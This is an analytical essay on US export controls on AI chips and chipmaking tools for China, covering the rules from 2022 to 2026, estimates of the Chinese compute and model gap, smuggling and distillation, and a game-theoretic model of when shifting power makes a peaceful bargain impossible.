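# Chip export controls, the AI lead they prolong and China's willingness to bargain

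## What do the chip controls restrict, and what bargain are they supposed to help?

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology to certain countries, firms or uses, or allow it only under license. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the rules. The agency first justified them by citing Chinese weapons programs and surveillance, but US officials have also had the broader aim of staying ahead of China. Some supporters of the controls argue that even a temporary lead could give the United States the time and leverage to reach an international agreement on AI while it can still get good terms. Others worry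 that China will see the same lead as an attempt to keep it in second place, and will become harder to deal with or more dangerous.

### Chips and the machines that make them

An AI model is a program whose answers depend on a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they feed data through the program and an algorithm scores the output and shifts the weights slightly to improve it. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times, and for the most advanced models it takes large clusters of specialized chips. The computing power available to train and run models is usually called compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reported that leading developers had increased the compute and data behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and planned far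 larger clusters by the end of the 2020s.

Governments restrict compute because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to contain. Developers often publish the basic designs of their models, and competitors can reverse-engineer much of the rest. Chips are physical objects, and very few firms can make good ones. Nvidia, a US company, designs the leading AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates them. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced ones.

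Newcomers to chipmaking struggle because the work requires such precision. One chip in the iPhone 13 holds fifteen billion transistors, according to the legal scholars Bradford, Li and Waxman in their 2025 article *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*. The industry grades chips in nanometers, where a lower number means finer circuitry, and anything under ten counts as advanced. In 2023 the Chinese firm Huawei unveiled a seven-nanometer chip, a breakthrough for China, but Apple and TSMC were already discussing three-nanometer chips.

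A ban on chips alone would work only until Chinese factories caught up, so controls on chipmaking machines probably matter more in the long run. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that production inside China is another way for China to obtain the same chips. Controlling the machines also requires help from other governments, since much of the equipment comes from outside the United States. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), one of the proposals before the Senate in November 2026 would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions.

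How much compute a good model needs is less certain than the policy assumes. OpenAI reportedly trained ChatGPT on 10,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek claimed similar results from about 2,000 weaker ones. Bradford and colleagues note that this challenged the belief that a good model requires massive computing power. Compute still matters, because a developer with better methods can usually do even more with more chips. But the gap in chips is different from the gap in what the models can do, and may be much larger.

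### The rules, October 2022 to November 2026

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in stages from October 7, 2022. It required exporters to get a license to send China chips above a set level of performance, or computers containing them. Most applications faced a "presumption of denial," meaning that exporters could expect a refusal. Similar limits applied to goods for Chinese supercomputers, defined as machines capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion high-precision calculations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet. The rule also restricted advanced chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a license to support the production of the most advanced chips in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for.

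Much of the industry is outside the United States, so the Bureau relied on the foreign direct product rule, which puts a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if its makers used certain American technology, software or tools. By December 2024 the Bureau was prepared to presume that every integrated circuit anywhere in the world had been made using at least one US tool.

Most of the later rules aim to close loopholes in the earlier ones. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the performance thresholds, extended the license requirement to more countries through which chips might travel, and covered firms headquartered in China wherever they operated. A companion rule, the Bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), added more chipmaking machines to the controls. Companies had complained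 about the short notice in 2022. Officials replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. That is a fair point, and it applies to any control that a government announces in advance.

The December 2024 rule extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. The Bureau of Industry and Security had found that Chinese firms of concern were still buying machines from outside the United States that depended on US technology, so it expanded its jurisdiction to cover those machines.

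In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a license to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, with exceptions for recipients that the US government trusted. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and US partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

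Policy on individual chips meanwhile went back and forth. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay under the limits for China. In April 2025 the administration began to require a license for it, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. The H200 is considerably more powerful. President Trump said after a 2025 summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the Bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions, as the Federal Register (2026) printed them, are worth a look:

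- A chip must score below 21,000 on "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it handles, and must also stay under a limit on memory speed.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that American buyers will face no delays as a result.
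- An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they leave.

China itself then admitted only limited numbers of the chips, James reported in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

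The latest rule deals with chips that never enter China, because a Chinese developer can rent time on a data center in, say, Malaysia instead of owning hardware. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license for chips that they know will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, counted across linked sites. That equals about 570 chips at the performance ceiling in the January 2026 policy, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than the 10,000 chips reportedly used for ChatGPT. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, though it exempts qualifying buyers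 with US headquarters.

In a single year the administration opened a legal route for H200 sales to China and closed much of the rental market. Morrison Foerster still sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts", and the sequence of rules supports that view. But the reversals may matter as much as the trend to Chinese planners, because they make it hard to know how far they can rely on a promise of access.

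### Denying weapons or keeping a lead

Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser gave the broadest statement of what such controls were for. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told a technology summit that the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", needing to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that this no longer suited the strategic environment. He said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as the most advanced processors and memory.

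The old sliding scale let a rival expect to advance a fixed distance behind, while the new standard sets no limit on the lead. Sullivan was talking about chips rather than AI itself, and he did not name China in that passage, but elsewhere in the speech he described a competitor determined to overtake the United States and ready to spend almost without limit. He also said the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown that export controls could be more than a preventive tool and serve as "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries.

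The first regulations used narrower language. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the uses it feared: faster military decisions, autonomous systems, electronic warfare, the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and mass surveillance. It wanted to limit China's AI and supercomputing for purposes contrary to US interests, wording that would allow other purposes. But the chip controls also apply to civilian buyers. The Bureau justifies this by pointing to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between civilian research and the arms industry and so makes it hard to tell who will end up using an item.

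This is a serious argument, because a government with a narrow aim may need a broad instrument if it cannot tell military buyers from commercial ones. But most weapons do not need the newest chips. Bradford and colleagues observe that the latest iPhone might use three-nanometer chips, while the latest US stealth fighter still relies on ninety-nanometer chips from about twenty years ago. The military case for the controls therefore has to rest on tasks that need a lot of compute, such as simulating nuclear explosions or running AI for planning and intelligence. Those tasks are real, but much of the immediate harm from losing the best chips falls on commercial firms.

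Over time, the official reasoning shifted from how chips might be used towards which country leads. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security described China's wish for an "independent and controllable" chip industry as a critical factor in its plan for a world-class military by 2049, which made the industry itself something to obstruct. A month later, in the diffusion rule, the Bureau stated that national security requires the United States to maintain technological leadership in the global AI industry. The November 2026 rule goes further. Its aim, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to undermine the ability of companies from listed countries to train advanced models on US chips, with no condition about armies or weapons.

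The January 2026 rule on the H200 fits this story less well. It permitted sales of a strong chip, up to a volume cap, as long as China's capabilities did not overtake those of the United States. That looks much like the sliding scale that Sullivan had declared out of date. The policy still aims to keep the United States ahead, and the Federal Register text explicitly refers to American "technological superiority".

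The distinction determines what China could offer in exchange for relief. If Washington's concern is weapons, Beijing could in principle propose inspections of data centers, or a credible separation between civilian and military users, and ask for chips in return. If Washington wants the largest possible lead, China could satisfy it only by ceasing to compete. Bradford and colleagues report that China takes the broad view of the US measures, regarding them as an attempt to contain its economic and military growth, and has responded by pursuing self-sufficiency. Official language supports either reading, so a cautious government in Beijing would probably plan for the worse one.

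### A lead as a means to an agreement

The Bureau explains its rules in terms of weapons, surveillance and leadership. It does not list an AI agreement with China among their purposes. Others argue that the controls could help bring one about, but their argument has several steps, any of which could fail.

Fewer chips should leave China with less compute, and so with models some months or years behind those of the United States. That lead lets the United States delay a system that looks dangerous, or spend a year negotiating, without losing first place. The United States also has things that China wants, including the chips themselves. It uses both advantages to secure an international regime, meaning a lasting set of rules between states with some means of checking compliance. Such a regime might, for example, cap the size of training runs and let inspectors into data centers. The lead has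 to last until diplomats have written these rules, which then have to hold after it fades.

Political scientists call the least that a side will accept in a negotiation its *reservation value*, which depends on what that side expects to get without a deal. Suppose China expects to draw level with the United States in five years on its own. It would be foolish to sign a treaty that kept it behind for twenty. If the controls lead it to expect that catching up will take thirty years, the same treaty starts to look tolerable. This is the main way a longer lead could get the leader better terms.

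The *bargaining range* is the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Fighting harms both sides, so two governments can usually find such a deal. One reason they sometimes fight anyway is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both would prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. If the United States promised to share the benefits of advanced AI and never to use its superiority for coercion, China would have to ask what would hold a future president to that promise once the superiority had grown. Washington may have a similar doubt if China accepts limits while it is behind, since China might not keep to them after it catches up.

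A side that expects to be in a worse position later, and trusts no promise about the future, may consider attacking now, even without any new ambition or grievance. This is called a *preventive attack*.

Supporters of the controls can argue that without them China would soon be roughly equal to the United States in AI, and neither country would have time to spare for safety or much reason to accept limits that might help the other win. The controls keep the United States far enough ahead to slow down when it needs to. They also reduce what China can expect to gain by refusing a deal, because a country that is unlikely to win the race has a strong interest in rules that would bind the winner. The United States can make those rules more attractive by offering access to the chips it now withholds. On this view, the United States should negotiate while it still leads, and anything that shortens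 its lead makes an agreement less likely and its terms worse.

The opposing argument is that a lead large enough to extract concessions from China is also large enough to frighten it. By signing an agreement, China would give up its chance to catch up in return for promises from a country that will be stronger next year than it is now. Beijing could instead invest heavily in its own chip industry until the controls lose their effect, retaliate with the supplies it controls, and refuse to discuss AI with a government whose declared aim is to stay as far ahead as possible. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the lead is about to become permanent, they may decide that an attack or an act of sabotage is less dangerous than waiting, and the controls would then have brought on the confrontation that an agreement was meant to prevent.

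## How much do the controls slow China, and for how long?

The controls can help bring about an agreement, or frighten China, only if they change the size of the American lead. In late 2026 that lead was much larger in chips than in models. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was producing perhaps a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, but Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of only about seven months since 2023.

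Most of the public estimates come from one research group, Epoch AI. It explains its methods in detail but reuses some figures across estimates, so a mistake in one figure could affect several estimates.

### Chip quality

Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, updated in September 2026, starts from published specifications. Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950, does roughly half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at low-precision arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027. It expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

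The main cause is lithography. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei depends on, cannot buy the most advanced machines, so it prints fine circuits through repeated passes with older ones. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Huawei nonetheless plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20 percent, so most of the gain has to come from larger pieces of silicon and from more of them in each package. Larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect, and a package with more pieces wastes more good silicon if it fails.

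Huawei also makes up for weak chips by wiring more of them together. It planned to ship a system of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard unit links 72. Epoch AI considers linking chips the area where Huawei competes best. But distant chips in such a large system have to share congested links, and Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how much this slows the system.

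Software widens the gap further. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia's chips. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, but only to run finished models for users.

### Chip output

Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 percent of the total computing power of those Nvidia makes, and no more than 6 percent even at the edge of the uncertainty range. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, but Nvidia's are much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic, Huawei's output comes to about 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. An earlier forecast by the Council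 on Foreign Relations, which deliberately assumed very high production at Huawei, also put the figure at 4 percent for 2026, and at 2 percent for 2027.

SMIC's factories are not the tightest limit in the short run. High-bandwidth memory is, as the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis had predicted. Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026:

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
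|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out during 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The table may overstate even the Chinese share. Downing (2026) reported on November 25, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker was yet producing this memory in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the memory it was shipping. DeepSeek's order alone would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks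 Huawei can make this year.

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand.

Some analysts are much more optimistic about China. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* expects Chinese AI processors to overcome their constraints in 2027 or 2028. It reports that Huawei's revenue from them rose almost fourteenfold in nine quarters, from a small base to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, which gives $7.5 billion for the whole of 2025. The two figures probably cover different products. Revenue is also a poor guide to computing power, because it rises with prices as well as output.

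Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for China, in which its wafer starts for high-bandwidth memory grow 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. Huawei could therefore remain well behind even if the forecast is wrong by a wide margin.

### Shares of the world's compute

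A country's stock of compute also includes the chips it has bought from abroad. Epoch AI calculated from chip sales that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share was falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production to trace where chips have ended up since 2022. Its estimate, from October 2026, is 72 percent in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Smuggled chips may come to another 3 percent of the world total, which would explain much of the difference between the two figures for China.

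Satellite images offer a partial check on how this compute is spread out. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that one large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the United States.

### The lag in models

Epoch AI also combines test results into an index of model ability and uses it to estimate how long Chinese developers take to match each American advance. Since 2023 the delay has averaged seven months, with a range of four to 14. Every model that topped the index in that period was American. The newest entries date from around December 2025, so the average is weak evidence about the delay in 2026.

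The evidence for 2026 is only indirect. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, had run four months behind the best closed models since January. This compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot AI announced in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the American model Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, and that an independent index ranked it third, behind two American models.

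Stanford University's AI Index went further in April, calling the gap in model performance "effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reported, with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. It also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas no Chinese model has ever led Epoch AI's index. The two indexes evidently measure different things, and a small difference in score does not convert easily into months. A lag of between a few months and a year fits most of the evidence.

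China can stay this close with a tenth of the world's compute because one training run uses only part of the national stock, and it can concentrate its best chips on a few models. The shortage should hurt more when companies want to serve hundreds of millions of users, run large numbers of AI agents or try many experiments at once. So China may be slightly behind in models but much further behind in the economic and military use of AI, and it is not obvious which gap would matter more in a negotiation.

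### How compute and know-how leak through

Smuggling also adds to the compute China gets from its own factories and legal imports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China. The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips that indictments and journalists allege went missing on the way to lawful buyers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers on the Chinese gray market by how much each one sells. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent, so the final range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

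Two cases dominate the allegations. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and investigators suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of sending on chips it had imported for data centers in Southeast Asia. Trade statistics also suggest diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Better enforcement could shrink this trade, but enforcement is partly a diplomatic choice. President Trump suggested in November 2026 that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, the Associated Press reported.

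Renting is potentially a much bigger leak, and the least understood. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents that the main US cloud companies hold, subtracts what American AI developers rent, and estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million. The top of that range is an upper limit rather than a best guess, but it is more than four times all the compute physically in China, so nobody can say with much confidence how short of compute Chinese developers are. None of these figures reflect the November 2026 rule on remote access, which is only weeks old.

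Stockpiling can delay the effect of a control only once. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers accumulated about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before controls on it took effect. Huawei had also obtained about $500 million of advanced wafers from TSMC through another company. These purchases supported much of Huawei's production in 2025, so the 2024 controls are only now starting to have their full effect.

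Scarcity also gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to look for more efficient algorithms, as DeepSeek did, though American companies can soon adopt the same methods. Gains from efficiency are hard to separate from gains from copying. US security agencies maintain that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it extracted from American models.

That extraction is known as distillation. A developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers everywhere do this, often with their own models. The most detailed accusation of abuse is a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says they got around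 geographic blocks through resellers known as transfer stations. It alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a competing model. The agencies judge distillation to be "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

The advisory infers this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and does not measure how good the Chinese models would have been without them. It also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so they could have helped only with later versions.

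The security expert Dmitri Alperovitch gives distillation a smaller role, calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, as Just Security quotes him. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found increasingly sophisticated distillation meant to offset the chip controls. Reuters noted that the spread of distillation could make the controls less effective because Chinese developers can build on the abilities of their American rivals. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last as American companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

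A developer that relies mainly on distillation will tend to stay behind the models it copies, since those have to exist first. Its lag would be short but persistent, and American companies could lengthen it by restricting access to their best models, though they would lose some sales. If Chinese developers owe most of their progress to their own research, such restrictions would gain the United States much less time.

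### What would China have built without the controls?

All of these estimates describe the actual gap. The effect of the controls is the difference between that gap and the one that would exist without them, but nobody can observe a gap without controls. Comparing the periods before and after the controls helps little, because there is hardly any record of the current AI race without them. The controls began in October 2022, and ChatGPT appeared the following month.

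The effect on compute, though, is probably not small. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, which suggests Huawei would buy more from them if it could. Nvidia would also have sold more chips to China without the controls. A report summarized by TrendForce estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have advanced China's computing capacity by at least two to three years. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so a shipment of that size would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's whole output for the year.

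Still, China would not have matched the United States in compute even without the controls. Its six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026. Some have large profits from other businesses, and the state could have helped, but money would have limited their purchases. The controls therefore do not account for the whole gap in compute. Their effect on models is even less certain, because Chinese models have stayed close to American ones.

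Critics of the controls argue that restrictions that hurt China now also push it to build an industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* warns that if AI develops slowly, the controls could become counterproductive by speeding up China's technological independence. Supporters reply that Beijing had already decided to pursue independence, so the controls do no harm in that respect.

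As supporters of the controls argue, China seems to have chosen to build its own chip industry before they were imposed. It set up a national chip fund with about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and named chips as a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018. The fund received another 204 billion yuan in 2019, but by then the United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist, so this is weaker evidence of what China would have done without US restrictions.

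The critics have a better case on speed. A third round of the fund in May 2024 raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two rounds combined. Some increase was probably coming anyway, since each round had been larger than the last. But the controls also changed what private companies do, which may matter more than the subsidies. Chinese AI developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it. With Nvidia largely shut out, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed large orders with Huawei, and their engineers are finding the faults in its software. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Huawei and its domestic rival Cambricon were on course to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. Beijing has contributed by discouraging purchases of the Nvidia chips that are still permitted, so the controls are only part of the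 cause.

China is also working on techniques that the controls barely restrict. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, which packs in more transistors without finer printing, and the US does not restrict most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes such machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the final quarter. Huawei does not expect to use stacking in its AI chips until 2030, about two years after Nvidia, and large stacked chips are very hard to make without defects.

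Beijing was already aiming for self-sufficiency before 2022. The controls have probably made Chinese companies pursue it harder while denying them the tools they most need. Until about 2030, the lack of tools should slow China more than the extra effort speeds it up. Forecasts beyond that are based mainly on Huawei's own plans.

### Two ways the gap could develop

The disagreement about self-sufficiency is about what happens after the controls have had their main effect. Suppose the leader's models start 12 months ahead, and without controls this lead would shrink by one month a year. With controls, it grows by two months a year for three years and peaks at 18 months. It might then go back to shrinking by one month a year. Or the rival's new chip industry might mature, so that the lead shrinks by three months a year until it is gone. These numbers are invented, and only the direction and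 relative speed of the changes matter.

| Year | No controls | Controls, and the gap stays wider | Controls, and the gap later closes faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 9 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 9 | 3 months | 12 months | 0 months |
| 12 | 0 months | 9 months | 0 months |

The time the leader has to negotiate depends on how large a lead it needs to keep. Suppose it wants to stay at least nine months ahead so that it can pause for a long time. Without controls, it has three years to reach a deal. With controls, it has twelve years if the gap stays wider and six if the gap later closes faster. So the controls can give the leader more time even when they also speed up the rival's recovery.

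That changes if the leader needs a smaller lead. If three months is enough, the leader has nine years before its lead shrinks to that size without controls, but only eight with controls that make the gap close faster. In this example, controls make no difference if the leader needs four and a half months, because its lead falls to that level after seven and a half years either way. A leader that needs a big lead should therefore favor controls more than one that could negotiate from near parity.

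The faster path also puts more strain on any agreement the two sides sign, because the agreement has to hold without a lead sooner. If they sign in year five, the rival catches up four years later instead of seven.

The two paths with controls are identical for the first three years, so a government could not tell during that time which one it was on. Current forecasts for Chinese chips are also consistent with either path, since they mostly show a wide gap until 2030 and become speculative after that. If the AI systems that most need international rules arrive before 2030, the controls will have helped the leader on either path. But if those systems take a decade or more, the leader may have waited through the years when it was in the best position to negotiate.

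Both paths also assume that a shortage of chips makes China's models lag further behind, but there is little sign of that so far. China's share of the world's compute has fallen, while its models have stayed within a few months to a year of the best American ones. If that continues, the United States may be able to use AI much more widely than China, but it could pause its most advanced work for only a few months before a Chinese developer caught up.

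## When does a shift in power make a peaceful bargain impossible?

A side that expects its lead to shrink, or its deficit to grow, has a reason to settle matters early. Political scientists have worked out when that reason is strong enough to rule out every peaceful deal, and it depends much more on how fast power is changing than on who is ahead. They had territory and armies in mind rather than chips, so their models apply to AI only to the extent that AI would change which side wins a conflict. Nobody knows how much it would, and a 25-fold gap in chip output cannot be assumed to produce a 25-fold gap in military strength.

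### Why a better deal can be out of reach

Because war is costly, two governments that agree on each side's chance of winning should be able to divide the stakes in proportion to those chances instead of fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) identified two reasons they might still fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and good reasons to bluff about it. Or they may understand each other perfectly and still face a commitment problem, which better intelligence and franker diplomacy would not solve.

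In Fearon's example, German leaders ran a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because Russia was growing stronger. Russia might have wished to promise that it would never push so hard in the Balkans as to endanger Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to pursue a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to tolerate it. The promise was not worth making because it was plainly unenforceable. Fearon concludes that a declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects to be invaded. By this logic, Chinese leaders could have reason to attack even if they did not think the United States planned to attack them, as long as they believed that a much stronger United States would dictate terms.

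Eleven years later, Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* showed that several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately share one mechanism. In each, a large and rapid shift in power makes promises about the future worthless. These include preventive wars, surprise attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and wars over sources of power, such as a strategic border region.

### Deriving the condition

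Suppose two sides divide something worth 1 in each period. All later periods together are worth F to them today, and F is finite because leaders care less about the distant future. The declining side would win a war with probability p1 if it fought now and p2 if it fought later. War would do damage worth c1 to the declining side and c2 to the rising side, both valued as of today. The winner takes everything from then on.

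If the declining side fights now, it can expect

p1 × (1 + F) − c1

If it keeps the peace, the most that the rising side can give it in the present period is everything, which is worth 1. The future is harder to give away. The rising side will later be able to get (1 − p2) × F − c2 by fighting, so any promise to accept less than that is not believable. This leaves at most p2 × F + c2 for the declining side. Its best possible peace is therefore worth

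1 + p2 × F + c2

No deal can hold if the first amount is larger than the second. Rearranging the terms gives

**F × (p1 − p2) > (1 − p1) + c1 + c2**

The left side is what the declining state stands to lose in every future period as it weakens. The right side is the extra share it could receive today plus the costs both states avoid by not fighting, which together are all that can offset the loss.

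Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down if the increase in what the rising side could secure by force from this period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus. The surplus is everything at stake minus what the two sides could secure by force today, which here equals c1 + c2. The rising side could secure (1 − p1) × (1 + F) − c2 now and, as seen from today, (1 − p2) × F − c2 later, so the increase is F × (p1 − p2) − (1 − p1). This exceeds c1 + c2 exactly when the inequality above holds.

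### A worked example

If leaders value each period at 90 percent of the one before, F is 9 and the total at stake is 10. Suppose the declining side has a 0.40 chance of winning today, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.5.

Fighting today is worth 3.5 to the declining side and 5.5 to the rising side. These add up to 9 out of 10, so peace saves 1. If somebody could enforce a permanent division, both sides would prefer it to fighting as long as it gave the declining side between 3.5 and 4.5.

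Nobody can enforce it, so the outcome depends on how far the declining side expects to fall. If its chance of winning will drop to 0.15, the left side of the condition is 9 × 0.25, or 2.25, and the right side is 0.60 + 1, or 1.6. Bargaining fails because even if the rising side gave up everything today, peace would be worth at most 2.85 to the declining side, less than the 3.5 it would get from fighting. If the chance will drop only to 0.35, the left side is 0.45, peace can be worth as much as 4.65, and a deal exists. Bargaining fails when the expected fall is more than about 18 percentage points.

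The two sides can fail to reach a deal even when one exists. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising side makes all the demands, and once it is strong it will demand the most that the declining side will accept. The rising side's war cost drops out of the condition because it never has to share what it saves by avoiding war. Most of the declining side's cost drops out too. With the same numbers, the right-hand side of the condition shrinks from 1.6 to 0.65, and a fall of a little over seven points is enough to cause an attack. A fall of ten points, from 0.40 to 0.30, lies between the two thresholds, so peace is possible only if something stops the rising side from using all of its later strength. An international regime might do that if the stronger side would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from the extra demands.

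### How the cost of war changes the answer

Suppose the two sides' combined costs are 10, the value of everything they are arguing about, instead of 1. The right side of the condition becomes 10.6, while the left side cannot rise above 3.6, its value when the declining side expects to have no chance later. No fall in power is then large enough to make an attack worthwhile. In this example, combined costs of 3 would be enough to ensure that.

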